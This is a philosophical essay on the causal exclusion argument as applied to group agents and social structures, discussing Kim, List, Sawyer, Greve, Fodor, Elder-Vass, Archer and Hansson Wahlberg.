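# Do group attitudes cause anything? The causal exclusion argument and the realization-insensitivity reply

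## Kim's exclusion argument and its application to groups

When a company sues a rival, the plaintiff is the company and not its managers, employees or shareholders, as Christian List notes in *Do group agents have free will?* (2023). People explain such a suit much as they would explain one person's act, by saying that the company believed the rival had copied its patent, wanted damages, and so formed the intention to sue. Yet individual people took every step. Directors voted, a manager signed an instruction, and a lawyer filed the complaint. According to the causal exclusion argument, as applied to groups, these people's mental states and acts were already enough to bring about the suit, so the company's intention had nothing left to cause. This argument adapts one about mind and brain by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019). It raises the question of whether explanations that cite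 what companies, courts and states believe or want are causal explanations or only a convenient way of talking about their members.

Suppose the company has a board of five that decides by majority, and the board has voted four to one to sue. A group attitude is a belief, judgment, goal or intention that people ascribe to a group as a whole, such as the company's intention to sue. The member profile is the complete combination of the members' relevant states at the time. It includes how each director voted, what each believed about the patent, what the chief lawyer wanted and whose orders the junior staff were ready to follow.

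Most philosophers in this debate assume that group attitudes supervene on facts about individuals, so that group-level facts cannot differ unless some individual-level facts differ. If the company had not intended to sue, somebody in it would have voted, believed or wanted something else. The reverse does not hold, since one director could have voted the other way without changing the company's intention. The combination of individual votes and attitudes that made the company intend to sue is the intention's realizer on that occasion. Other combinations could have realized the same intention, so it is multiply realizable. Counting only votes, 16 of the 32 ways in which five directors can vote yield a majority for suing, and the number grows quickly if their reasons are counted too.

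### Mind and brain

Kim aimed the argument at nonreductive physicalism, the view that reality is in some sense wholly physical but thoughts and desires are not identical with physical states. Kevin Morris (2022), in *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, illustrates the argument with someone raising an arm. A belief and a desire seem to explain why the arm goes up, and certain neurons fire at the same moment. The argument runs as follows.

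1. Distinctness. The belief and desire are not identical with the firing of the neurons.
2. Supervenience. The belief and desire supervene on the person's physical states, here the firing of the neurons.
3. Causal closure. If a physical event has a sufficient cause at a time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time. For the arm's going up, that cause is the firing of the neurons.
4. Exclusion. If a lower-level state is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes that effect, cases of overdetermination aside.
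5. No systematic overdetermination. Minds and brains do not regularly overdetermine what bodies do.

It follows that the belief and desire did not cause the arm to go up. The standard example of overdetermination is a firing squad in which two bullets strike at once and either alone would have killed. A belief and its neural realizer are unlike the two bullets, because the neurons determine whether the person has the belief, while neither shot determines whether the other occurs.

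The same conclusion applies to thinking as well as bodily movement. Block (2003) explains in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* that one mental state can cause a later one only by causing the physical state on which the later one supervenes, and that physical state already has a sufficient physical cause. According to Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, it follows that if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical ones. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim accordingly treated beliefs and desires as reducible to physical properties, rather than concluding that minds have no effects. He made an exception only for the felt qualities of experience, which he still considered distinct.

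Anyone who wants to keep minds both distinct and effective has to deny another premise. Dualists deny closure, but few of Kim's opponents are willing to, and most attack exclusion instead. Kim once called the principle "virtually an analytic truth". Morris thinks this was a mistake and cites an example from Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane. When a hammer rests on soft clay and dents it, the hammer and its head both cause the dent, but nobody would call this overdetermination. The example refutes the broad claim that an event can have two distinct causes only when they overdetermine it, but not the narrower principle in the list above, since a hammer does not supervene on its head. Morris also discusses an objection from Karen Bennett that applies to the narrower principle as well. She argues that where one cause necessitates the other, there seems to be no reason why an effect should not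 have both.

Morris proposes to rest the exclusion argument on simplicity. The firing squad's two shots each have some effects of their own, such as separate noises, but on the nonreductive view every effect of a mental cause also has a sufficient physical cause. Mental causes would then be a whole category of causes that are always surplus, which is a reason to doubt the view. Morris thinks the dispute should be argued on this ground but does not claim that simplicity settles it.

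Block objects that the exclusion argument proves too much. If causes at each level are excluded by causes at the level below, and physics has no bottom level, then nothing causes anything. Physicists have not settled whether there is a bottom level, but whether cancer ever causes death does not depend on the answer, so Block rejects the exclusion principle. This is a good reason to think that something in the principle is wrong, though it doesn't identify the error. Block also assumes that without a bottom level there would be no causation, which he admits one could question.

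The premise about overdetermination has drawn less criticism. Kim argued that if mental and physical causes overdetermined an action, the mental cause would still have produced the action in a situation without the physical one, which would violate closure. Block replies with the example of Cain strangling Abel. If the two men had eaten food made of different molecules for ten years, different molecules would have taken part in the strangling, but Abel would still have died. In the nearest situation without the actual realizer, another realizer may be present, which leaves closure intact. List and Peter Menzies later developed similar ideas into a full reply, arguing that the exclusion principle holds for some causal systems and fails for others.

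How plausible the exclusion argument seems depends a good deal on one's view of causation. Kim tended to think of causation as production, in which one thing brings about another through a process or mechanism, as when nerve impulses contract a muscle or a lawyer's keystrokes send a complaint to the court. On this view, if neurons fully produce the raising of an arm, it is hard to see what the belief could contribute. Block objects that if causes are sufficient for their effects because of causal laws, and there are such laws at several levels, then the contributions at different levels cannot be added up. Morris also reports Barry Loewer's worry about whether production has a place even in physics.

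The main alternative is difference-making, on which the effect occurs if the cause does and does not occur otherwise. On this account, the company's intention caused the suit if the company would not have sued without it, and would still have sued with it had other things been slightly different. Nothing needs to be physically transferred from the intention to the suit. Philosophers who hold such views, including Loewer and James Woodward, think the views give exclusion no support, although Michael Baumgartner disagrees about Woodward's version.

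### Group and members

List describes a "social analogue" of Kim's argument, according to which corporate intentions cannot have effects because "all the causal work takes place at the level of the individual members". For the company, the premises are as follows.

1. Distinctness. The company's intention to sue is not identical with the member profile or with any part of it.
2. Supervenience. The company's intention supervenes on the member profile.
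3. Individual-level closure. If something that a group does has a sufficient cause at a time, it has a sufficient cause at that time in the states of the group's members.
4. Exclusion. If the member profile is causally sufficient for the suit, no distinct state that supervenes on the profile causes the suit, cases of overdetermination aside.
5. No systematic overdetermination. Companies and their members do not regularly overdetermine what companies do.

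So the company's intention did not cause the suit. List states the argument in order to answer it, and his answer relies on difference-making.

Others have used the exclusion argument against group agents, or at least argued that defenders of group agents must give something up to answer it. In *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, András Szigeti holds that a group can be responsible for an outcome only if it had causal control over that outcome, and points out that, by the exclusion principle, group properties that supervene on properties of individuals can have no effects. Szigeti thinks a counterfactual account of causation can avoid this problem, but only by reducing the individuals' responsibility.

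Horia Tarnovanu's doctoral thesis, *Causation and responsibility* (2015), argues that group agents would be redundant because they would overdetermine, causally and morally, the effects that their individual members already cause. On this account, non-reductive views cannot coherently explain how a group acts on the world with relative independence from its members. Tarnovanu's *Causal Issues for Non-Redundant Realism* makes the same objection to List and Philip Pettit, who defend the reality of group agents while trying to keep their view compatible with individualism in social science. The objection there rests on overdetermination where one supposed cause constitutes the other, and on the difficulty of saying how much each contributes. The thesis recommends fictionalism, on which we keep talking about what companies want because the talk is useful, but do not take it as literally true.

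The overdetermination half of this seems to me-too easily borrowed from the firing squad.

A theory is in trouble if it posits coincidences everywhere, like two independent shots striking at the same instant. A company and its members acting together is no coincidence, since the members make up the company. The demand that the company's intention make a separate contribution is harder to answer. Testing for one would mean removing the intention, holding every member's state fixed, and seeing whether the suit still goes ahead. Supervenience makes this impossible, because members in the same states always yield the same intention. Tarnovanu can take this as a sign that the intention adds nothing, while a defender of difference-making can reply that it was the wrong test.

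Replies to the argument differ in which premise they reject, much as they do for minds. A sceptic about group agents denies distinctness and treats "the company intended to sue" as shorthand for a pattern among individuals. List objects that a group's attitude on an issue is not in general the majority's attitude or any other simple summary of the members' attitudes on it. That alone does not establish distinctness, since the group's attitude could still be a complicated summary of the members' attitudes. Multiple realizability provides a stronger argument. If many profiles of members' attitudes would each have given the company the intention, the intention is not identical with the actual profile. Frank Jackson and Pettit keep the exclusion principle and say that a higher-level state can be relevant to an explanation without itself having effects.

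### Whether the members are enough

Individual-level closure is much weaker than physical closure. *Explaining Causal Closure* states Kim's thesis that if a physical event has a cause at a time, it has a physical cause at that time. Physicalists can believe this because they think nothing lies outside the physical domain, but a company's members are only a small part of the world it acts in. The suit begins only if the court's filing system works, a clerk accepts the papers and the law allows companies to sue. If any of these conditions failed, the same member profile would produce no suit.

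A defender of the argument can reply that neurons don't raise an arm unaided either, since somebody might have tied it down. But physical closure still guarantees that some physical state, one that includes the arm being untied, is sufficient for the arm to rise. No comparable principle guarantees that any state of a group's members is sufficient for the group's effects. The defender can say instead that the members' states are sufficient given the circumstances, but the company's intention may also be sufficient given the circumstances, so sufficiency no longer favors the members' states. Morris's appeal to simplicity is also weaker for groups, because it requires the higher-level causes to be superfluous in every case.

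List raises a further disanalogy in a footnote. Mind and brain are plausibly two levels, but individuals and groups are both intentional agents. A person can therefore deal with a company as another agent, for example by suing it, whereas neurons cannot deal with a person in this way. List advises treating the company as a black box when it deals with outsiders and opening the box when studying its internal workings.

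Supervenience on the members is also open to doubt, and Brian Epstein has argued against it. In *Supervenience and the social* (2015), Daniel Little summarizes an earlier paper in which Epstein argues that social facts often depend on physical facts that are not about individuals, as when there can be no cellists without cellos. Little adds the example of a baseball game in which every pitch and swing stays the same, but the team forfeits because its pitcher turns out to have been ineligible. Little accepts Epstein's conclusion but doubts that much follows for sociologists, who can still study how individuals' actions produce social outcomes.

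Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues against the thesis that the attitudes of a group's members completely determine the group's attitudes. Epstein first sets aside two arguments that fail to refute it. The first is that outsiders often decide who belongs to a group, as the President and Senate do for the US Supreme Court. Even so, the members' attitudes might settle everything else once the membership is fixed. The second is that the content of a member's belief may depend on the environment, but in that case the environment bears on the group's attitude through the member. To refute the thesis, Epstein needs something that bears on the group's attitude without first bearing on any member's.

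An art collection shows how this is possible. Matisse helps determine what one painting in the Barnes Collection is. Albert Barnes, who assembled the collection, helps determine what the collection is, but not what any of its roughly 4,000 objects is. Epstein's older argument for a similar gap in groups starts from action. A group's actions depend partly on external and material facts. Its attitudes must fit its actions to play their role, so they depend on such facts too. A critic can reject the step that says attitudes must fit actions, which assumes that attitudes are states defined by how they work together.

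The newer argument concerns content. George remembers "the categorical something-or-other" and Martha remembers "the something-or-other imperative". They have a thought about the categorical imperative only as a pair, and only the pair's thought gets its content from the experts who know what that is. Epstein says such cases are not yet worked out enough to be conclusive. That seems right, since one could reply that each fragment already depends on the experts.

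The point is easier to make for the company, because Epstein regards corporations as hybrids, entities made up of more than people, and thinks nobody should expect members' attitudes alone to fix the attitudes of a hybrid. Suppose the board had split three to two, and the company's charter, which no director has read in years, requires four votes for a lawsuit. Whether the company has resolved to sue arguably depends on whether the charter requires three votes or four, even though the directors' states are the same in either case.

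An exclusionist can still exclude the company's intention by widening the lower level to include the members, the outsiders, the charter, the filing system and any relevant history. The intention supervenes on that larger state, physical closure supplies a sufficient cause within it, and the exclusion premise applies as before. But the larger state includes much that plays no part in producing the suit. The signing of the charter decades ago, for example, may help to fix what the company now intends, but it is not part of what moves the papers today. If the exclusionist removes such parts, what remains may no longer fix the intention, in which case the narrow exclusion principle does not apply. The broad principle would still apply, but the hammer example refutes it.

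Even if the repair works, the argument no longer shows that the members caused the suit and the company did not, because the sufficient cause is now a large physical state in which the directors and lawyers are only some of the parts. The lawyer's intention to file itself supervenes on the lawyer's brain, so the argument, if sound, threatens the causal role of individual minds as much as that of companies.

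## Social properties that individuals realize in many different ways

Like the company's intention to sue, many social properties seem to be multiply realizable. R. Keith Sawyer used this point to defend social causes in general, in articles from 2001 onwards and in the book *Social Emergence* (2005). His position, which he called nonreductive individualism, is that only individuals exist, so a church or a team is nothing more than some people and the relations between them. But he also held that some social properties cannot be reduced to the properties of individuals, and that these social properties influence what individuals do.

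One of Sawyer's examples is the property of being a church. The Catholic Church has bishops who ordain priests, many Quaker meetings have no clergy, and a new congregation may be a dozen people in a living room. Each of these is a set of people who stand in certain relations. Philosophers call this a token identity, because it identifies one particular church with those particular people in those relations. A type identity would require one kind of arrangement that all churches and only churches share, and it is hard to see what that could be. Cresswell (2021) explains in *Sawyer's Theory of Social Causation* that Sawyer accepted token identities but thought that social types often had no counterpart among the properties of individuals.

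### Fodor on money

The argument comes from Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). Fodor was mainly interested in whether psychology reduces to neurology, but his main example came from economics. According to Gresham's law, people who hold good and bad money of the same official value spend the bad and keep the good. A law of this sort has the form S → T, meaning that situations of kind S bring about situations of kind T. Reducing it to physics requires a physical kind P that occurs exactly when S does, a physical kind Q that occurs exactly when T does, and a physical law P → Q. The statements that match S with P and T with Q are called bridge laws, and Fodor reads them as identifying each S event with a P event and each T event with a Q event.

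P is hard to find. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a check. A physical description that covers them all would be a long list joined by "or" (P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ), which Fodor calls "wildly disjunctive". T will match a similar list, Q₁ or Q₂ or … or Qₘ. A bridge law must also hold for possible money, so the first list would have to include currencies that nobody has thought of yet.

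Fodor doubts that physics could have a law about the lists themselves, because he thinks laws are about natural kinds, which are roughly the categories that appear in the laws of some science. Many categories are not natural kinds. For example, no science has a law about things that have traveled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Joining two natural kinds with "or" does not always make another natural kind either. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and it is a law that friction causes heat. It is also true that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, but Fodor does not think this is a law. So the economic law's counterpart in physics is true but is not a law, and the reduction fails.

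Fodor considers the question ultimately empirical and does not offer his argument as a proof. He admits that a critic can accept disjunctive laws, but the critic would then need another account of natural kinds. The sunlight example is also weaker than he needs, because sunlight and friction have little to do with each other on any description, while wampum and dollar bills are at least both money.

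The mechanisms are still physical. If the economic law has no exceptions, then for each item on the first list, a physical law connects it to some item on the second, such as P₁ → Q₄ or P₂ → Q₁. If some way of exchanging money leads to nothing on the second list, the economic law has an exception even though no physical law does. Fodor counts it as an advantage of his view that it allows such exceptions, since the laws of psychology and economics do have them.

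### From irreducible properties to social causes

Sawyer adapted Fodor's argument about psychology and neurons to sociology and individuals. Suppose it is a law that churches with strict rules keep their members longer. If the different arrangements of individuals that can make a church strict have little else in common, then no law about individuals corresponds to this one. Sawyer inferred that there can be irreducibly social laws, and that the social properties in them can be causes.

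Sawyer called this supervenient causation. The members' present states and relations determine which social properties the group has, and those properties then constrain what individuals do next, much like the sociologist Émile Durkheim's claim that social facts constrain people from outside. On this account, a church's history matters only through what its members are like now. Sawyer also held that a social property can affect people who are not aware of it, just as a thought can affect neurons that are not aware of it.

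The inference seems to rely on the idea that a property is a cause if it figures in the law that covers the case. This might be enough if the social property were the only candidate cause. But if Fodor's picture carries over, each strict church has its own realizer, and a lower-level law connects that realizer to the members' staying. No single lower-level law covers all strict churches, but each church still contains a sufficient cause among its individuals, which is all the exclusion argument requires.

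### Greve's objection

Jens Greve used Kim's argument against Sawyer. In *Emergence in Sociology*, Greve (2012) argues that Fodor's case for irreducibility cannot support downward causation, in which social properties act on individuals, because it rests on assumptions that do not fit any systematic account of such causation. He concludes that Fodor's argument is compatible with individualism but does not support nonreductive individualism.

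Suppose the members of a strict church vote to shun a man who has broken its rules, and he leaves town. The votes, his neighbors' refusal to greet him and his own distress were, in the circumstances, enough to make him go. Other churches shun people by quite different procedures, or have no members in common with this one, but that doesn't change what made this man leave. In a later restatement, *Replik zu Gregor Bongaerts und Rainer Schützeichel*, Greve (2016) makes much the same point about social disintegration. Disintegration can occur in families, groups or organizations, but it doesn't follow that it exists or acts apart from the individuals who realize it.

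Greve adds an assumption that is easier to dispute, that something can have independent effects only if it can exist independently. A belief cannot exist without a brain or something like one, so this assumption casts doubt on whether beliefs, as well as churches, can have independent effects. Yet Greve wants to count intentions, beliefs and motives as causes of what people do. Greve therefore needs a difference between mental states and social groups that explains why the argument applies only to the groups.

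Sawyer might try to avoid the objection by appealing to token identity. If the church's shunning of the man just is the members' shunning of him, then there is one event and nothing for it to compete with. But Sawyer wanted the event to have its effect because it was the act of a church, and the identity of the events does not secure that. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, also doubts that Sawyer is entitled to the identity. Sawyer defines an event as an object's having a property at a time. On that definition, two events are identical only if they involve the same object, the same property and the same time:

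[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t′] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = t′.

Sawyer says that the social property differs from the individual one, so the events differ too. Hansson Wahlberg allows that a trope theory, which treats this church's being a church as a particular thing, might save the claim that the events are identical. Without such a change, Sawyer has two distinct events, one supervening on the other, and the exclusion argument applies to them.

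In *Response to “Emergence in Sociology”*, Sawyer (2012) replied that he had already answered Kim's criticism, using work by philosophers of mind whom Greve had not discussed. His answer again relied on wild disjunction. He also argued that Greve had not shown that the autonomy of the social is a different issue from the autonomy of the mental. As evidence of irreducible group properties, he cited studies of improvised theater and social networks.

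In 2013, Greve agreed that a few regularities connecting the two levels would not destroy the autonomy of sociology, and that whether social properties are irreducible is partly an empirical question. But he argued that such regularities make this autonomy a matter of degree, and that Sawyer's examples did not undermine the metaphysical premises of Kim's argument. Greve's argument is stronger, because Kim's argument can be applied to one case at a time, and the variety of a social property's realizers consists in facts about other cases. To block Kim's argument, Sawyer would need a principle on which those other cases help determine what the cause was in this one, and wild disjunction alone does not supply it.

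### Do the realizers have something in common?

Sawyer's social properties may not even be wildly disjunctive. The company board shows that a property can be multiply realizable without being wildly disjunctive. One short description in terms of individuals, "at least three of the five directors voted to sue", covers every pattern of votes that yields a majority for suing. In *Social emergence*, Elder-Vass (2014) accepts that the social properties Sawyer discusses are multiply realizable but denies that they are wildly disjunctive.

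Cresswell uses Sawyer's own research to argue against him. Sawyer studied actors who improvise scenes, and found that stable, unplanned patterns emerge from their turns. No single actor's turn explains the scene, and what the actors have established so far limits what each can do next. But Sawyer also identified eight improvisation games, each with its own rules, and reported regularities that explain many of the actors' interactions. Cresswell argues that if regularities connect the scene with what individual actors do, the actors' turns are hardly a wild disjunction. The actors also had to learn rules, such as not writing the script in their heads, and follow them on stage. So the social pattern did work through individuals' awareness, contrary to what Sawyer said about neurons and people.

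A defender of Sawyer could reply that rules leave a great deal open. Two actors can establish that their characters are brothers through remarks, gestures or jokes, and no list could cover all the ways of doing it. But however they do it, both actors then treat the characters as brothers, and this is again a description of individuals. Cresswell recommends discarding wild disjunction but keeping the idea of social causation, at least for small groups.

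The historical sociologist Margaret Archer likewise called wild disjunction "wildly inappropriate" to her 800-page comparative history of state education. Her verdict is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as Cresswell points out, she wrote mostly about governments, parties and teachers' unions, and much less about individuals. An account of the same two centuries in terms of individuals alone might well be wildly disjunctive.

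Greve claims that the social differs from the mental here. Fodor assumed that the higher and lower sciences have different vocabularies, and Greve asks whether this is true of sociology. A suicide rate, for example, is a count of individual suicides relative to a population. Groups and organizations are more complicated, but Greve thinks they too may be analyzable in terms of individuals. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds, roughly, that people form a "plural subject" of a goal when they have expressed to each other a willingness to accept it jointly. Greve reads this as reducing the group to its members' intentions, though a critic could object that the word "jointly" already presupposes the group.

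Wampum, dollar bills and checks, Fodor's examples of money, have nothing interesting in common physically. But they do have something in common at the level of individuals, since people accept each of them in payment and expect others to do the same. So money may be a wild disjunction for physics but a fairly orderly category for a science of individuals. The comparison with neurons hides this possibility, because neurons have no expectations about one another.

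How much a science of individuals can capture depends on which terms it may use. Hansson Wahlberg notes that individualists now often use terms such as "teacher", "inmate" and "president", although earlier critics argued that such terms make sense only in a theory that also has "school" and "prison". He requires that an individualist theory not refer directly to social objects or properties, which apparently still allows it to describe people as *believing* that something is a church. A theory that can describe such beliefs is more likely to identify what churches have in common than one that can describe only where people stand and what sounds they make.

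Hansson Wahlberg nevertheless thinks that the social sciences are irreducible, for a reason unrelated to multiple realizability. He denies that a social object is identical with the individuals who compose it, whereas the usual argument accepts this identity and denies only that social kinds match individual kinds. A team is one thing, whereas its players are eleven things. The team can also survive the replacement of a player, while that collection of players cannot. If the team is not identical with its players, then "is a team" does not apply to the things that an individualist theory is about, so the theory has no predicate that applies to exactly the objects that are teams. This would establish irreducibility more directly than Sawyer's argument does, but it would also make the group more clearly distinct from its members, so the exclusion argument would apply in full.

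### Kinds and single cases

In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) observes that reductionism often combines two claims, that physics can explain every individual occurrence the special sciences can explain and that physics can explain every higher-level law. Many philosophers think multiple realizability refutes both, and Sober criticizes their argument. Fodor's own argument is about laws. He accepts that each event in economics or psychology is also a physical event, and he leaves the mechanisms to physics. The exclusion argument concerns individual occurrences, such as the man's leaving town, so a person can accept everything Fodor says about laws and still believe that the members did all the causing.

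Ross defends multiple realizability against Sober by returning to the explanation of types of outcome. Even if one congregation's seating habits helped to keep its members, a sociologist would learn little from them about why strict churches in general keep theirs. A higher-level factor can explain a type of outcome better because it controls more of the instances, and Ross regards this difference as objective, independent of what anyone finds interesting. If that is right, social properties may have an explanatory role that their realizers lack. But the argument relies on a view about what makes one factor a better causal explanation than another, and multiple realizability contributes only the fact that the instances differ in detail.

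Multiple realizability is not enough even to rule out reduction. As Wilson (2024) points out in *Replies*, a reductionist can identify a multiply realizable property with the disjunction of its realizers, so an opponent has to explain what is wrong with that identification. Fodor's explanation depends on his account of laws and kinds. A reductionist can also reduce the property locally, identifying it with different realizers in different settings. Greve cites Kim's example of heredity, whose causal role one can identify with the workings of DNA in a given species, even if something else might play that role elsewhere. Similarly, one could identify the intention to sue with a majority vote in one company and with something else in a company run by its founder.

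Multiple realizability therefore supports a case against reduction, together with further assumptions, but it does not by itself show that the church or the company causes anything. Elder-Vass does believe that social properties are emergent and have causal significance, but "despite" being multiply realizable, not because of it. He traces their significance to the causal powers that a group has through the relations among its parts.

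## School systems and organizations as holders of causal powers

Elder-Vass takes the idea of causal powers from critical realism, a school of philosophy that Roy Bhaskar founded in the 1970s. On the older covering-law model of causation, one event causes another when a general law connects events of those two kinds. Critical realists instead say that things have causal powers because of how their parts are put together, and that an event happens when the powers of several things combine. A thing can also have a power that never operates. Water in a sealed bottle has the power to put out a fire, even if no one ever opens it.

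Kim argues that a sufficient cause of an event leaves nothing for any other cause to do. Bhaskar, by contrast, expected most events to have causes of several kinds. In *Emergence and the Realist Account of Cause*, Elder-Vass (2005) quotes his view that laws limit what happens without determining it, so that different principles can control the same event at once. The laws of physics by themselves, for example, allow a lawyer either to file a complaint or to tear it up. But closure concerns the complete physical state, and that state together with the laws may determine whether she files. To escape the exclusion argument in this way, a critical realist has to say that even the complete lower-level state leaves something open.

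According to the Critical Realism Network's *Thinking about the Re-emergence of Emergence in Social Theory*, Bhaskar held that causal processes at a more basic level never fully account for what an emergent structure does. He seems to have applied this view to society. Elder-Vass wants to attribute powers to structures themselves without making so strong a claim.

### Relational emergence

For Elder-Vass, a causal power is an intrinsic aspect of a thing that can have an effect on the world. A power is emergent if the whole has it, no part has it alone, and all the parts together would lack it unless they stood in certain relations. Water's power to put out fires is emergent, because separate hydrogen and oxygen lack it. Mass is not emergent, because he takes a molecule's mass to be the sum of its atoms' masses. A fence with a post box attached doesn't count as a whole, because attaching the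 box creates no new power.

This is relational emergence. In strong emergence, nobody could explain the whole's powers from its parts and their relations, even in principle, and Elder-Vass doubts that this ever happens. Chemists can explain why water is liquid by describing its atoms and the bonds between them, but water is still liquid. Similarly, he thinks an organization still has its causal powers even if we can explain them from its parts and their relations.

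He also insists that the parts do not cause the whole to have its power. Causation takes time, whereas the atoms and bonds at a given moment make up the water at that same moment. Similarly, a company's members make up the company, and the company then affects the world.

Something must also keep the parts in their relations. When a boy at Rugby School first picked up a football and ran with it, nothing made it likely that anyone would do it again. Rugby became a lasting practice only when other institutions developed to support it. Margaret Archer's history of state education examines how such arrangements last and how people change them.

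### Inherited school systems

Archer compared education in England, Denmark, France and Russia between 1789 and 1975. The modern state school systems in France and Russia were centralized, while those in England and Denmark were decentralized. She describes change as a cycle in which people are born into a structure that earlier people left behind, reproduce or change it by acting and arguing within it, and leave the result to the next generation.

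On Archer's account, the structure has its effect by giving people interests. It divides a population into those who gain from keeping things as they are and those who gain from change, according to positions they did not choose. Cresswell illustrates this with English schoolteachers after the Education Act of 1902. The decentralized system gave them a better bargaining position against the central government than before, and their union used it to win better pay, more autonomy and higher status. Individual teachers tried new methods, and the union helped turn some of these experiments into national changes. English education therefore changed gradually.

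The teachers' influence peaked in the 1960s with the Plowden Report. Their success divided them between those who wanted more radical reforms and those who only wanted to keep what they had won. The government set about recovering its authority, and the cycle began again with a different distribution of interests.

The present teachers cannot have created a school system that existed before they were born, and this is supposed to show that the structure is more than what they do. Sawyer replied that any effects the structure has now must come through the individuals on whom it now supervenes. Archer answered that a structure's past and present are continuous. The union's bargaining power, built up over decades, did not stop operating once the Plowden Report appeared, and people continually reproduce or resist the structure.

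Archer is right that the history matters, and the exclusion argument is compatible with that. When local authorities opposed the Education Act of 1918, earlier reformers were among the causes, because they had given the authorities their position. The reformers' role doesn't exclude that of the officials of 1918, just as the person who lays a fuse and the burning fuse can both cause an explosion. The exclusion argument concerns the structure as it stood in 1918. By then the authorities' position consisted of what officials, ministers and teachers knew, wanted and were able to do, along with statutes, budgets and buildings. If all of that was sufficient for the opposition, the structure that supervened on it still seems to have had nothing left to cause.

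Archer also grants that individual actions are the causal origins of complex social phenomena. She objects to tracing everything back to them because, for something as large as a school system, we cannot know the causal chain. This is a good reason for a historian to write about unions and ministries, but the chain can be complete even if nobody knows it.

### People in roles

An organization has clearer parts than a national school system. In *The Causal Power of Social Structures* (2010), Elder-Vass argues that the social structures with causal powers are specific groups of people, not "society" in general. An organization's members occupy roles with norms about how to act in them. A person who accepts a role comes to believe that she ought to follow its norms and changes her behavior accordingly, and the organization acts through her when she acts in that role.

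Norms depend on what Elder-Vass calls a norm circle, a group of people committed to endorsing and enforcing a norm with one another. Ten people might each privately think employees should be punctual. If they also expect one another to praise punctuality and complain about lateness, they will probably be more punctual than their private opinions alone would make them. Elder-Vass attributes the extra conformity to the circle.

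Elder-Vass's example of an organization's power comes from a dispute with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Latour wrote a history of Aramis, an automated transit system planned for Paris, and explained the project through the individuals who spoke for ministries, companies and voters. In *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory*, Elder-Vass (2008) objects that these officials could not have committed the money without their posts. Without the organizations, there would have been no funds and so no project. He accepts that other factors, including the officials' own aims, also helped determine what they did.

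The same reasoning applies to the company that sued its rival. If five strangers with the directors' opinions about the patent had met in a café and voted four to one, no lawsuit would have followed. The directors can start one because of their relations to one another, to the staff and to the company's lawyer.

### Whose power is it?

An individualist can agree with all of this. Hansson Wahlberg (2014), in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures*, points out that no sensible individualist denies that organized people can do things they could not do separately. Game theory, which individualists like Jon Elster favor, is entirely about interaction. If the officials committed the money because of how they were related, why not say that the related officials did it, and leave the ministry out?

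Hansson Wahlberg distinguishes two tests for whether a whole has a power of its own. Elder-Vass compares the organized members with the same people scattered, and finds that they can do more when organized. Hansson Wahlberg would keep the members organized and ask whether the whole adds anything to what they do. He thinks only a power that passes this stricter test would be interesting, and he finds none in Elder-Vass's examples. A queue reduces conflict, but the people standing one behind another seem to be enough to produce this effect. A norm circle needs people with certain beliefs and commitments. An organization needs people who think they hold certain roles in it, but he suggests that the organization itself could be a fiction.

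Elder-Vass answers with the redescription principle. On this view, the officials stand in the relevant relations only when there is a ministry, so an individualist who explains the ministry's power by citing the officials and their relations is still citing the ministry as the cause, under another description.

Hansson Wahlberg took this to mean that the ministry is identical with the related officials. He objected on the grounds he later gave for denying that a team is identical with its players. In *Redescription, reduction, and emergence*, Elder-Vass (2014) replied that Hansson Wahlberg had misunderstood the principle. On his view, the members compose the whole without being identical with it, but the whole's causal capacities cannot be distinguished from those the members have when so related.

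This clarification makes the exclusion problem worse. If the ministry is distinct from the related officials but has exactly the same powers, removing it would make no difference to what happens. Hansson Wahlberg argues this in *Causally Redundant Social Objects* (2014) by imagining a world in which all the officials exist, with the same relations and powers as in ours, but do not compose a ministry. No causal test could show that our world is not like this, so he sees no reason to believe in the ministry. He also cites Kim's remark that one can call the higher-level cause a redescription of the lower-level one only if one identifies the two. Elder-Vass can keep the exclusion principle by denying that the ministry is distinct from the related officials, but if he accepts that they are distinct, he faces exclusion.

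The imagined world is open to question. Hansson Wahlberg supports it with the Humean idea that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, which is plausible for separate things, like a match and a fire, but much less so for a whole and its parts. If people hold the posts, obey the orders, keep the accounts and do everything else that ministry officials do, it is hard to know what more it would take for them to compose a ministry. Hansson Wahlberg says that his objection doesn't really need the Humean assumption. Without it, he can still say that the ministry contributes nothing further, but this is a weaker complaint, because Elder-Vass never said that the ministry contributes anything further.

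Elder-Vass also argues that the reasoning used to eliminate ministries would eliminate persons too, since they are made of cells. Block raised a similar worry about Kim's argument. Hansson Wahlberg replies that a widespread problem is still a problem, and that some philosophers do deny that composite objects exist. He adds that an individualist could claim that persons, unlike organizations, have powers beyond those of their related parts, but he declines to say whether they do. He offers no evidence for this difference, which anyone who wants to keep persons but eliminate companies would need.

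### Causes, or what counts as an individual?

The two sides mostly agree about what would happen. The officials can commit the money only when they are suitably related to one another. The two sides disagree about whether these relations belong to the individual level or to the whole. Zahle, in *How to Circumscribe Individualist Explanations*, argues that Elder-Vass gives no reason to adopt his way of distinguishing individualist from holist explanations. Porpora, in *On Elder-Vass* (2007), criticizes Elder-Vass from the other direction, for conceding too much to individualism. Both criticisms make sense if Elder-Vass accepts most of the individualist's causal story and then describes it in terms of wholes.

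Suppose a man wrongly believes that he is an official of a Ministry of Bridges. His belief alone won't get a bridge built, but one may well go up if colleagues take his orders, the treasury pays his bills and courts enforce his contracts. An individualist will say that people's beliefs and dealings with one another were enough to get the bridge built, while Elder-Vass will say that there is now a Ministry of Bridges. I don't see what experiment could decide between them, and the answer wouldn't matter to the engineers who built the bridge.

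Believing in causal powers doesn't settle the matter either. Hansson Wahlberg notes that Bhaskar took the notion from the philosopher Rom Harré, who harshly criticizes the idea that social structures have effects, including in work with Charles Varela.

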